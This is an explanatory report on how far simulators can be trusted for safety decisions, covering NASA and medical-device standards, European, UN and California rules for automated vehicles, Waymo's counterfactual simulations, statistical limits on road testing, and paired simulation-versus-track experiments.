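Engineers used a model outside such limits after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of NASA's space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, they assessed the possible damage to its heat-resistant tiles with Crater, which was calibrated on small pieces of debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the foam was several hundred times larger in volume than those pieces. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because the model was known to exaggerate the effects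 of small debris. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA wrote its modelling standard partly in response to that investigation. Under the standard, analysts reporting a result must warn the decision-maker if they used the model outside its limits or if it failed to meet its acceptance criteria. The Crater result could not show whether Columbia's wing was safe, and such a rule would have required someone to say so in writing.

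### How the three schemes differ

The steps are similar, but the schemes produce different things at the end.

| | Maturity model | NASA-STD-7009B | ASME V&V 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Physics simulations in engineering | Models that inform NASA's decisions, from design to retirement | Computer models of medical devices |
| What assessors grade | Six elements, from geometric detail to uncertainty | Factors that include the origin of the data, past use and management | Thirteen factors in verification, validation and applicability |
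| Scale | Levels 0 to 3 | Levels 0 to 4 | The team defines its own steps for each factor |
| Role of the stakes | Higher levels suit weightier decisions | A matrix of influence and consequence shows how critical the model is | Model risk guides how rigorous the work on each factor must be |

Barbedienne and colleagues praise the maturity model because its fixed levels make it easy to see where a simulator is weak, although they think it applies mainly to three-dimensional models. They consider NASA's standard more demanding, since engineers have to review its requirements after every change to the simulation model, and therefore best suited to high-stakes simulations.

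V&V 40 is the most flexible because the team sets the goals and then argues that meeting them is enough, so a developer can fit the work to an unusual device. But two teams with the same model might set different goals, and a reviewer has to judge the reasoning each time instead of looking up a level.

### A simulator that replaced animal trials

A diabetes simulator shows what a regulator can do with a well-chosen context of use. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In an automated dosing system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program calculates the insulin dose and a pump delivers it. An overdose can make the patient lose consciousness or die, so developers used to test these programs on animals before testing them on people.

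In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) describe it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*. The simulator contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who respond differently to food and insulin. It also models the errors of particular glucose sensors and how particular pumps deliver insulin.

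The developers first built their model of how the body handles a meal from detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes, then adapted it to type 1 diabetes. When they compared the virtual patients with real ones, the amount by which a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar varied similarly in both groups. The simulator also reproduced glucose readings from clinical studies of children and of adults whose blood sugar researchers had deliberately lowered.

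The FDA accepted the simulator for deciding whether a dosing program was ready for a first trial in people, but not as proof that the program worked in patients. Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues then designed a program entirely on the simulator and tested it on 20 adults in hospitals in the United States, Italy and France (*Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus*, 2010). The design took less than six months, whereas animal trials would have taken years. Each patient spent one session dosing under a doctor's supervision and another with the program controlling the doses for 14.5 hours. Episodes of low blood sugar at night fell from 23 to 5 with the program.

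Products for home use needed much larger trials. One such product was Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the Virginia research. Before the FDA cleared it, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) followed 168 people in their daily lives for six months. Two thirds of them used the system, and their share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%.

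The simulator was far from complete. The 2008 version represented responses to single meals, and its developers only later added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. These gaps were tolerable because a doctor was in the room during the next stage and could stop a program that had passed in simulation but gave a patient too much insulin. Animals were also an imperfect stand-in for patients, so the simulator had to be compared with them and not with a perfect test.

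A driving company could make a similar argument for using simulated runs to decide when a new software version may go on the road with a safety driver. It would need a much better simulator to argue for removing the driver.

### What the driving rules demand

European approval rules let manufacturers use simulation for part of the case, but the physical tests described earlier are compulsory. Part 4 of the third annex sets the conditions for simulation. A manufacturer must take its simulator through steps much like those above and record the results in a "simulation handbook". It must also keep every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, so that others can trace each result to the exact program. The manufacturer must show that the people who validate and use the simulator are competent. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March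 2026, mainly to allow unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, and left Part 4 unchanged.

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer chooses the measures of agreement, the validation scenarios and the acceptable error. It has to justify that error for the purpose of the test, but the regulation sets no figure. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) offers voluntary guidance, including about thirty pages on the credibility of simulators. It states that the manufacturer also defines the acceptable risk for the vehicle as a whole. The regulation's only number for that risk, one death per ten million hours of operation, is given as an example.

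The text requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios that the validation did not cover. This is hard to apply because no finite set of comparisons can guarantee such performance, so an assessor will have to decide what level of support is reasonable.

UN Regulation 171 has a similar annex for driver-assistance systems, where a human remains responsible. In the version published by the European Union, Annex 5 has almost the same title as Part 4, and its principles also concern the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of connected programs that make up a simulator.

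The rules that the United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it has no direct force there. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each signatory is expected to start incorporating some or all of a global regulation into national law, but may report in writing that it cannot.

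Both versions make the simulator part of a larger safety case that also includes track and road tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* explains that Regulation 185, which takes effect in January 2027, requires manufacturers to state how they measure coverage of the operational design domain and what target they set. Assessors check whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a reason to stress this. Still, the clauses it quotes require "reasonable coverage" and leave the manufacturer to propose what that means.

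GTR 26 takes a similar approach to the simulator itself. Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, read the draft for *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Manufacturers have to describe the simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft set no minimum level of realism and required only that the simulator's quality be in proportion to risk. London suspects that the drafters avoided a threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on how its users configure it.

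Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a note on the draft of Regulation 185, they may do so in simulation, as long as the tests stay within what the simulator can handle. Such tests can reveal that a manufacturer picked easy scenarios, but if they run on the manufacturer's own simulator, they will miss anything that simulator leaves out.

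In October 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added a procedure for the simulator alone, ISO/PAS 34506. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. Its scope is the qualification of whole virtual test environments, in both open-loop and closed-loop use (ISO, 2026). It excludes individual models, such as a model of a camera or of the car's motion. It also excludes the performance of the driving system, so a company with a qualified simulator could still have an unsafe car. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that qualification covers how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how people use it. Qualification can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace that regulation's requirements.

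### Do these schemes reward accuracy or paperwork?

A company could complete much of this work without making its simulator any better at predicting collisions. For example, it could store old versions, train its staff and write a thorough handbook for a simulator whose simulated camera has twice the range of the real one. Barbedienne and colleagues call the existing frameworks "largely declarative" because the frameworks rely on developers' reports about themselves and give others few ways to check them. The researchers consider this a particular weakness when a supplier delivers the model.

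Oberkampf and colleagues, who created the maturity model, state that its levels describe how mature the modelling work is, not whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application. A high score therefore cannot replace comparing the predictions' accuracy with the accuracy the decision needs.

Car makers have complained about the same problem. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers in the United States, supported the global regulation but called its draft requirements for simulation "extremely prescriptive" because they covered even the qualifications of individual staff. It also complained that the draft gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers could not know when they had tested enough. The Alliance wants lighter regulation, but its complaints accurately describe a draft that specified working methods in detail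 without making clear how accurate the results must be.

Defenders can reply that the European rules require comparison with physical tests. A manufacturer has to choose measures of agreement, set thresholds and show that the simulator meets them. The authority may run physical tests to check the complete simulator. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report every year whether their performance is consistent with its pre-launch assessment. The attention to people and procedures is meant to prevent misuse. Crater had been compared with experiments, but it still misled engineers who applied it to the wrong kind of debris.

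A single accuracy threshold for all simulators would not solve the problem either, because the threshold must depend on the context of use, which the manufacturer usually knows best.

These schemes do include accuracy, as the reply says, but this doesn't establish that a simulator satisfying them is accurate. When one company picks the scenarios, the measure and the threshold, it can choose a comparison that its simulator is bound to pass. Part 4 rightly places the choice of threshold in the analysis before validation, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to show the threshold to the authority before the results are in. The authority's physical tests are also optional. A reviewer can make up for much of this by asking for the individual paired results, including the failed ones, and by choosing some test conditions after the company has finalized the simulator.

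### When good parts make a poor whole

Even an honest and accurate validation may cover only the parts of a simulator, when the safety claim depends on the whole. A driving simulator combines models of the road, the sensors, the car and other road users, often from different companies. Barbedienne and colleagues argue that engineers cannot infer the credibility of the combination from the credibility of its parts.

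One reason is that tolerable errors add up. A company might accept any component whose error changes the stopping point by no more than two metres. If the simulated camera detects the pedestrian two metres too early, the car stops two metres too early. If the modelled electronics also react a tenth of a second too fast, that adds 1.4 metres at 50 km/h, and brakes that are 5% too strong add another 0.6. Each model passes, but together they make the simulated car stop four metres earlier than the real one.

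Parts can also affect each other in ways that testing each part alone would not reveal. When a car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera tilts towards the road. An engineer who validates the camera model on a level car and the brake model without a camera will not find out whether the car loses sight of a pedestrian while braking.

Barbedienne and colleagues point out that the data needed to validate a whole simulator are often missing. Early in a project there is no complete car to test, and suppliers may be unable to share their measurements. Suppliers also tend to protect their trade secrets by delivering compiled models that others can run but not inspect.

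Barbedienne and colleagues therefore propose estimating how much each part affects the result on which the decision depends, and concentrating the effort on the parts that affect it most. The sensitivity methods described above only partly help, because they rank single inputs, such as tyre grip, and not whole component models. Knowing that two of a model's 30 inputs matter does not show whether the model itself is crucial or nearly irrelevant. The paper also considers statistical tests from economics that examine whether one series of values helps to predict another. Engineers could apply these to the signals that pass between components. The tests can show that the camera model influences the braking model, but not that either model is right.

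The European regulation lets a manufacturer validate "one or more" of the component models, the vehicle system, the sensor system and the integrated whole, so a manufacturer could validate only the components. Barbedienne and colleagues say that all the frameworks they review, including this regulation, are designed for standalone models. That is slightly too strong, because the regulation does include validation of the integrated system as an option.

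ISO/PAS 34506 starts with the whole environment rather than the individual models. This would catch the four-metre error if someone runs the right paired test, but it could miss two large errors that cancel in the tested conditions. For a claim as serious as stopping for pedestrians, the company needs both kinds of comparison, and it needs to repeat the whole-environment comparison whenever a supplier replaces a part.

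## What did the dispute over disengagement counts show?

Companies that test self-driving cars on public streets usually put a trained driver behind the wheel to take over when something seems about to go wrong. In a disengagement, the automated driving switches off and a human takes control. For about a decade California made companies count disengagements, and the count became the best-known public measure of progress in the industry. Although the count came from real driving, nobody could tell from it how the cars would have done without their drivers, so developers turned to simulation to find out.

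### What companies had to report

Starting in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required the reports. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company testing with drivers had to report a disengagement when the car's technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Each annual report gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, who or what had switched the system off, and how many miles each car had driven.

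Anyone could divide a company's miles by its disengagements, and a higher figure seemed to mean a better car. Google used the measure to show its progress. Its rate for one type of disengagement improved from one per 785 miles in late 2014 to one per 5,318 miles a year later, according to figures on the website of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. But the group concluded from the same reports that the car still needed a steering wheel and a licensed driver, because the technology kept handing control back to a human.

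News outlets soon used the yearly reports to rank companies. But the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the reports for the year to November 2025, describes them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### Why the ranking misled

Companies did not all count the same events, because each judged for itself whether safe operation "required" a takeover. If a test driver braked for a pedestrian who looked about to step off the kerb but stayed put, one company might report the event, while another might decide that the car would have coped and leave it out. Even the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new regulations, says that the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine ones, although the text of that rule was narrower.

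The explanations were also hard to compare. Consumer Watchdog complained that Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, gave "perception discrepancies" as one of its most frequent causes of disengagement. Waymo explained the term only after the DMV demanded more detail, saying it meant that a camera, radar or other sensor component had failed to detect an object correctly.

The companies also drove on different roads. A mile on an empty suburban road gives a car far fewer chances to fail than a mile in central San Francisco, but the reports counted them equally. They also left out driving on private roads and in other states, so a company could fix its worst problems in Arizona and then bring the improved software to California.

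Small numbers of disengagements made the ranking even less reliable. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against about 13,000. But Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate ran from roughly 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. Even if both companies had counted disengagements the same way and driven the same roads, Baidu's cars could have been much better or clearly worse than Waymo's.

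The most serious objection is that disengagement counts give companies an incentive to intervene late. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would put people on the street in more danger without making the software any better. A careful company whose drivers intervened at the first sign of trouble would report a worse figure than a reckless one.

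The main reply was that the public had little else to go on. The journalist Andrew Hawkins, in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, called the reports the public's best glimpse of an often opaque process. A year later, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, he still took them as a reminder of how few other measures there were. As late as June 2025, San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted to keep them, and asked the state to include disengagement rates in a minimum set of measures, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and stranded vehicles (SFCTA, 2025).

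Both sides had a point, because the reports were more useful for some purposes than others. A list of takeovers with honest explanations can show where a system struggles, much as a simulated failure can, and a company that counts takeovers consistently can learn something from how its own count changes over time. Neither use requires counts to be comparable between companies, but ranking the companies by those counts does.

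### What California asks for now

The California DMV at first wanted to fix the count, and its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports with standard categories. Under the old wording, a company could leave out a takeover if it decided, using its own simulator, that safety had not required it. The proposal would have made companies report these takeovers too.

Manufacturers objected to the measure itself. In 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation questioned whether disengagements were a valid way to assess safety, and other companies argued that drivers often take over for routine reasons. The California DMV accepted this and dropped the requirement in its final rules, which it announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

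The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new text, replaces the annual count with several reports, most of them monthly:

- System failures: each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- Immobilizations: each time a car without a driver gets stuck and a person has to move it.
- Hard braking: each time the car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more.
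- Miles driven, and copies of the crash reports that companies send to the federal government.

Companies must also pass on notices from police officers who see their cars break traffic law. Applicants for a permit to test without a driver have to describe their safety case.

The rule on system failures keeps one idea from the abandoned proposal, that companies must report these failures regardless of what their simulations predict about the outcome. But companies still have to decide which takeovers count. If the sensors and computer work normally and the software misjudges a pedestrian, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. That argument might not succeed, because the California DMV's definition of a failure includes degraded performance, but two companies could easily classify the same takeover differently. The braking reports depend less on judgement, since a car's data show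 how hard it braked. However, they will miss many pedestrian encounters, because city streets often have limits below 35 mph.

### Simulating what would have happened

When a test driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Developers try to find out through counterfactual simulation, starting from the real situation and calculating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed early account. Its authors all worked for Waymo, and their method has four steps.

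Engineers take the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings. They feed these to the driving software and simulate how the car would have moved without the takeover. For the published results, they used the software version running on the car that day. A newer version would probably have done better, but developers had used the same takeovers to improve it, so the test would have been unfairly easy.

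The engineers then compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If the simulated car and another road user are never in the same place at the same time, the engineers record no contact. An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a crash, because the other person was reacting to what the real car did after the takeover. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the car behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through the simulated one.

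Where there is an overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person tries to avoid a collision. The modelled driver notices something unexpected, takes time to respond, and then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo built separate models for groups such as truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and fitted them to data from real crashes and near-crashes.

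In the last step, they check the new paths for contact. If there is any, they use national crash data to estimate how badly people might be hurt, based on what collided, how fast and at what angle.

This is better than a fully invented scenario in one respect, because everything up to the takeover really happened and the simulation only has to cover a few seconds. But the simulated outcome depends heavily on the assumed human response. Suppose the test car and the car behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the test car brakes to a stop. If both can brake equally hard, the driver behind avoids a collision by responding within 1.44 seconds, the time it takes to cover the 20 metres. The simulation will therefore show no collision if the driver is assumed to respond in 1.2 seconds, but will show one if the assumed time is 2 seconds.

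Real drivers vary, but for simplicity the published results use models that always respond the same way to the same situation. If one driver in ten would have taken longer than 1.44 seconds to respond, 100 events like this one would lead to about ten crashes, but a model fixed at 1.2 seconds would produce none. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic methods could capture this variation, and call their simulations "informative, but not definitive".

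Nobody can use a paired test to check a simulation of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, because the driver did take over. Developers can only test parts of the simulation. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company used a closed track to check, for example, that simulated hard braking matched the real car's. It could similarly compare its models of how people respond with what people did in recorded near-crashes. Outsiders could not make either comparison with the published data, because the models were proprietary.

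### What Waymo found in 2020

The results cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all of them in 2019 with a test driver on board. They also cover another 65,000 miles, driven into September 2020, with nobody behind the wheel. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the cars did not drive without a human in heavy rain or dust storms. Waymo included every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

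Waymo counted 47 contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 came from simulation. Two of the 29 had also been real collisions, but Waymo counted the simulated versions because the simulation predicted they would have been somewhat worse if the driver had not intervened.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
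| Sideswipe, both travelling the same way | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, usually at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Most of the contacts in the actual column were cases of someone driving into the back of the Waymo car, which a test driver can do little to prevent. Most of those in the simulated column were sideswipes and angled collisions, which an alert driver can often prevent. Anyone who looked only at the actual collisions would have concluded that the cars had almost no trouble at junctions. The simulated collisions showed that this was wrong, which is the best argument for using simulation.

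None of the 47 contacts reached the severity classes in which severe or life-threatening injuries are likely. Eight were bad enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated. Schwall and colleagues stress that other road users had broken a rule or made a mistake in nearly every case, including all eight. This matters for assigning blame, but it does not show that a better driver could not have avoided the collision. In 27 of the simulated cases, a human took over and no contact actually occurred. If Waymo's simulations are right, its test drivers prevented 27 collisions that its software would not have.

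The assumptions could also make the cars look worse. Late one night, another vehicle came towards a Waymo car in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the other driver would not react, because the circumstances suggested someone badly impaired or tired. If they had assumed that the driver would swerve, the simulation might not have produced this collision, the only head-on one in the data.

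The release also shows how much a disengagement count depends on its definition. Waymo counted every switch out of automated driving, for any reason, and found no simulated contact after more than 99.9% of them. If the 27 contacts were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one about every 226 miles. Four years earlier, the same project was reporting thousands of miles per disengagement, a difference surely due to California's narrower definition rather than to the cars becoming worse.

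Counterfactual simulation removes much of the incentive to intervene late, because test drivers can take over as early as they like and engineers can work out afterwards which takeovers mattered. But the result then depends on the simulator and its assumptions about how other people would have behaved. When the company that publishes the total also built the simulator and chose those assumptions, readers have to trust its judgement about as much as they did with the old reports.

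Waymo drove 65,000 miles without a test driver, which was too few to check the method. At the overall rate of about one contact per 130,000 miles, it could expect half a contact over that distance, and it had one.

### How many miles would be enough?

A company might avoid these arguments by driving enough miles to show how safe its vehicles are. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles that would take, starting from the death rate on American roads at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

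If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn).

A company that wants 95% confidence has to drive so far that a car as dangerous as the average human-driven one would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

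A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. The same reasoning gave the earlier result that 10,000 crossings without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,300.

Even this would show only that the car is probably no worse than the average. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to drive around 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

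By this measure, Waymo's 2020 data contained almost no information about deaths. At the national death rate, human drivers would have caused an average of 0.07 deaths in 6.1 million miles, with about a 94% chance of causing none. Less serious collisions happen far more often, so a company can estimate their rate from far fewer miles. But it has to argue that a car with fewer minor collisions will also cause fewer deaths. An automated car might, for example, almost never scrape a parked car and still have a rare fault that makes it fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed.

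Software updates make the problem harder because the formula assumes that r stays constant. Strictly, each new version would start again from zero, and a company that released one every six weeks would have to drive 275 million miles every six weeks. Companies want to count the earlier miles too. This is reasonable if the new version is at least as safe as the old one everywhere, but an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. To rule that out, the company would normally run both versions through a large set of simulated scenarios, so its road record would again depend on simulation evidence.

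Even if a company drove 275 million supervised miles without a death, it would only have shown that the car and its test driver together were probably no more dangerous than ordinary traffic. To make a claim about the car alone, the company would also have to argue what would have happened each time if the driver had not taken over. So far, developers have used simulations like Waymo's to do this.

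Supervised road testing is therefore a stand-in for deployment, just as a test track is. The streets and the other road users are real, but a human supervisor is there to deal with the car's mistakes, and that is the difference from deployment that matters most to the claim. In 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* rejected judging readiness from simulation alone or from actual driving alone.

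### Safer than which driver?

Once robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, there are no takeovers to simulate, and their crash record can be compared with that of human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the industry's safety claims, thinks this comparison still leaves out too much. One of his objections, which follows from the calculation above, is that companies should not claim to be saving lives until they have driven enough miles to know whether they are.

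In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that causing less harm overall does not by itself make a vehicle safe. A fleet could have fewer crashes in total and still put pedestrians at greater risk, or keep making a mistake for which a human driver would be found negligent. They want developers to reduce overall harm and also meet the standard of a careful and competent driver in each situation.

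Developers answer that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so holding back a safer system until nobody could fault it would also cause deaths. They add that they already use many kinds of evidence besides the crash rate. Schwall and colleagues described simulation, track tests and road tests as complementary, and warned that even a very good automated car cannot avoid every collision when other people drive badly around it.

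The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same accident. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo stated that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

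This is another counterfactual simulation, but here the engineers replaced the car's software with a model of a human driver. It supports Waymo's claim that the car reacted faster than a human would have. But the modelled driver starts in the same situation as the car, so the model cannot show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. That question matters under Koopman's standard, and a slightly lower speed would have been enough for the car to stop in time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph in the space available, the same braking would have stopped it from just under 16 mph.

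## How well do simulated driving tests predict results on real roads?

Paired tests, which are run both in simulation and in reality, are the most direct way to measure this, but few researchers publish them. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications for their October 2026 survey and found 235 studies that measured the reality gap (the difference between simulation and reality) in driving tests or tried to reduce it. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but only eight reported how often a system passed, failed or disengaged.

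Most of the other studies measured something that comes before the test's verdict. The survey found that 107 studies compared sensor readings or what the software detected in them, 96 compared how the system drove, 37 compared the car's physical motion, and 34 recorded safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two of these four kinds of measure, nine used at least three, and three used all four. A study with only one kind of measure cannot show whether a sensor error changes the car's braking and then causes a collision.

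Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to publish the results of paired tests as a table of four counts: passes in both, failures in both, false clearances and false alarms. They also ask for separate counts for routine cases and for cases near the pass mark. A single rate of agreement can be misleading. If a real car fails five of 100 track tests, a simulator in which it passes every test would agree with the track 95% of the time and miss every failure. Outsiders can rarely compile such tables, because 188 of the 235 studies in their survey report no public code, data or other material.

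### Rerunning simulated cases on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) still describes the most informative paired experiment with a full-size car. The team ran a Lincoln sedan with Apollo, an open-source driving system, at a test site in Concord, California, and built a detailed simulation of the site from laser scans and photographs. In every test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway and then walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stopped.

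The car passed if its centre stayed more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's. It failed about 2% of 1,294 simulated cases. The team then picked seven cases for the track: two failures, three passes that lay close to failures, and two clear passes. They ran each case several times with a dummy on a motorized platform, 23 runs in all.

Eight track runs repeated cases that had failed in simulation. Five failed again, including one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy, and the other three passed, making the simulated failures false alarms. Another 15 runs repeated cases that had passed in simulation. Fourteen passed again and one failed, making its simulated pass a false clearance. In that run, the software alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to get past, and the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation.

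One false clearance in 15 runs could mean many missed hazards, because far more simulated cases pass than fail. If five eighths of the roughly 26 simulated failures are real, the simulator found about 16 hazards. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 passes is false, it missed about 85. The true number missed is probably much lower, because the team deliberately chose three of the five passing cases from near the failures, and none of the five runs of clearly safe cases failed. But with only 15 runs, even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false clearance rate would extend from almost zero to about 32%.

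The track results also varied between runs of the same case. In five runs of one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. One of the two cases that failed in simulation failed twice on the track and passed twice. If a car fails a case half the time on the track, a single track run will disagree with a single simulated run half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. Researchers therefore need to repeat both tests and compare how often the car fails.

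Some of this variation came from the track, where an operator had to start the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown because the equipment could not start it automatically. To separate such errors from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. The team concluded that the simulation was good enough to find useful track tests but not to guarantee anything about the real car.

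Collecting even this much evidence was slow. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on about 25 runs.

### When a small error changes the verdict

Consider again the car that needs 16.2 metres to stop from 50 km/h in simulation. Suppose the real car reacts a tenth of a second later than the simulated one and so needs 17.6 metres. The outcome depends on where the pedestrian steps out:

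| Distance to the pedestrian | Simulated car | Real car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Hits | Hits | Correct failure |
| 17 m | Stops | Hits | False clearance |
| 25 m | Stops | Stops | Correct pass |

The error is the same in all three cases, but it changes the verdict only between 16.2 and 17.6 metres. If engineers spread their tests evenly between 10 and 40 metres, about 5% will be false clearances. If they concentrate on difficult cases between 15 and 19 metres, about 35% will be, even with the same car and simulator. The disagreement rate therefore depends on the tests as well as the simulator, and one company's rate can't be compared with another's unless their tests are similar.

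The track runs in Concord show the same effect. In one run, the real car's closest distance was 9.6 metres greater than the simulated car's, and both passed. In another, the simulated car came within 1.91 metres and the real car within 2.44. Both failed, but the run would have counted as a false alarm if the real car had stayed seven centimetres farther away.

### Tests with small cars

Researchers can run far more paired tests with a model car, which is cheap and can crash safely. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that steer by camera, using a car one sixteenth of full size on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. All three networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track, so the team made the task harder by degrading the camera images with blur, noise, artificial fog and other effects. They ran 285 of these conditions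 on the real track and the same number in simulation.

In a second experiment, the researchers added adversarial examples, which are patterns designed to trick the networks into steering the wrong way. The table compares both experiments with the full-size one.

| Experiment | False clearances among simulated passes | False alarms among simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size car, hesitating pedestrian | 1 of 15 | 3 of 8 |
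| Model car, degraded images | 25 of 86 | about 18 of 199 |
| Model car, adversarial patterns | 0 of 4 | 10 of 32 |

The figure of 18 is approximate because the published totals for the degraded images differ slightly, but the pattern is clear. The simulator was too lenient with degraded images, and 29% of its passes were false. It was too harsh with adversarial patterns, probably because they work better on clean simulated images than on noisy real ones. Changing the pass mark in the same direction for every test could not correct both errors.

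These numbers do not apply directly to full-size cars. The team trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so a difference between simulated and real results could come from the networks as well as from the simulator. They also used software to add the fog to both sets of images. The experiment therefore tests whether a network performs equally well on both sets with the same artificial fog, and cannot show whether simulated fog resembles real fog.

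Measuring only part of a driving system can make a simulator look more accurate than it is. Stocco and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the distributions of steering commands in simulation and on the physical car, but the physical car followed a more jagged path and its position in the lane differed significantly. They suggest that noisy images and the delay between a command and the car's response caused these differences.

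To catch false clearances, they also measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated laps, and proposed physical tests only for the passes where uncertainty was above the median. This would have exposed 21 of the 25 false clearances with 42 physical tests instead of 86, but a company making a safety claim would still have to account for the other four.

A later experiment asked which parts of the simulation cause the trouble. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a model car with a camera and a laser-type distance sensor in four ways:

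- a fully simulated car and room;
- a real car that moved physically but received simulated sensor data;
- a real car whose real sensor data had virtual obstacles added, known as mixed reality;
- a real car among real obstacles.

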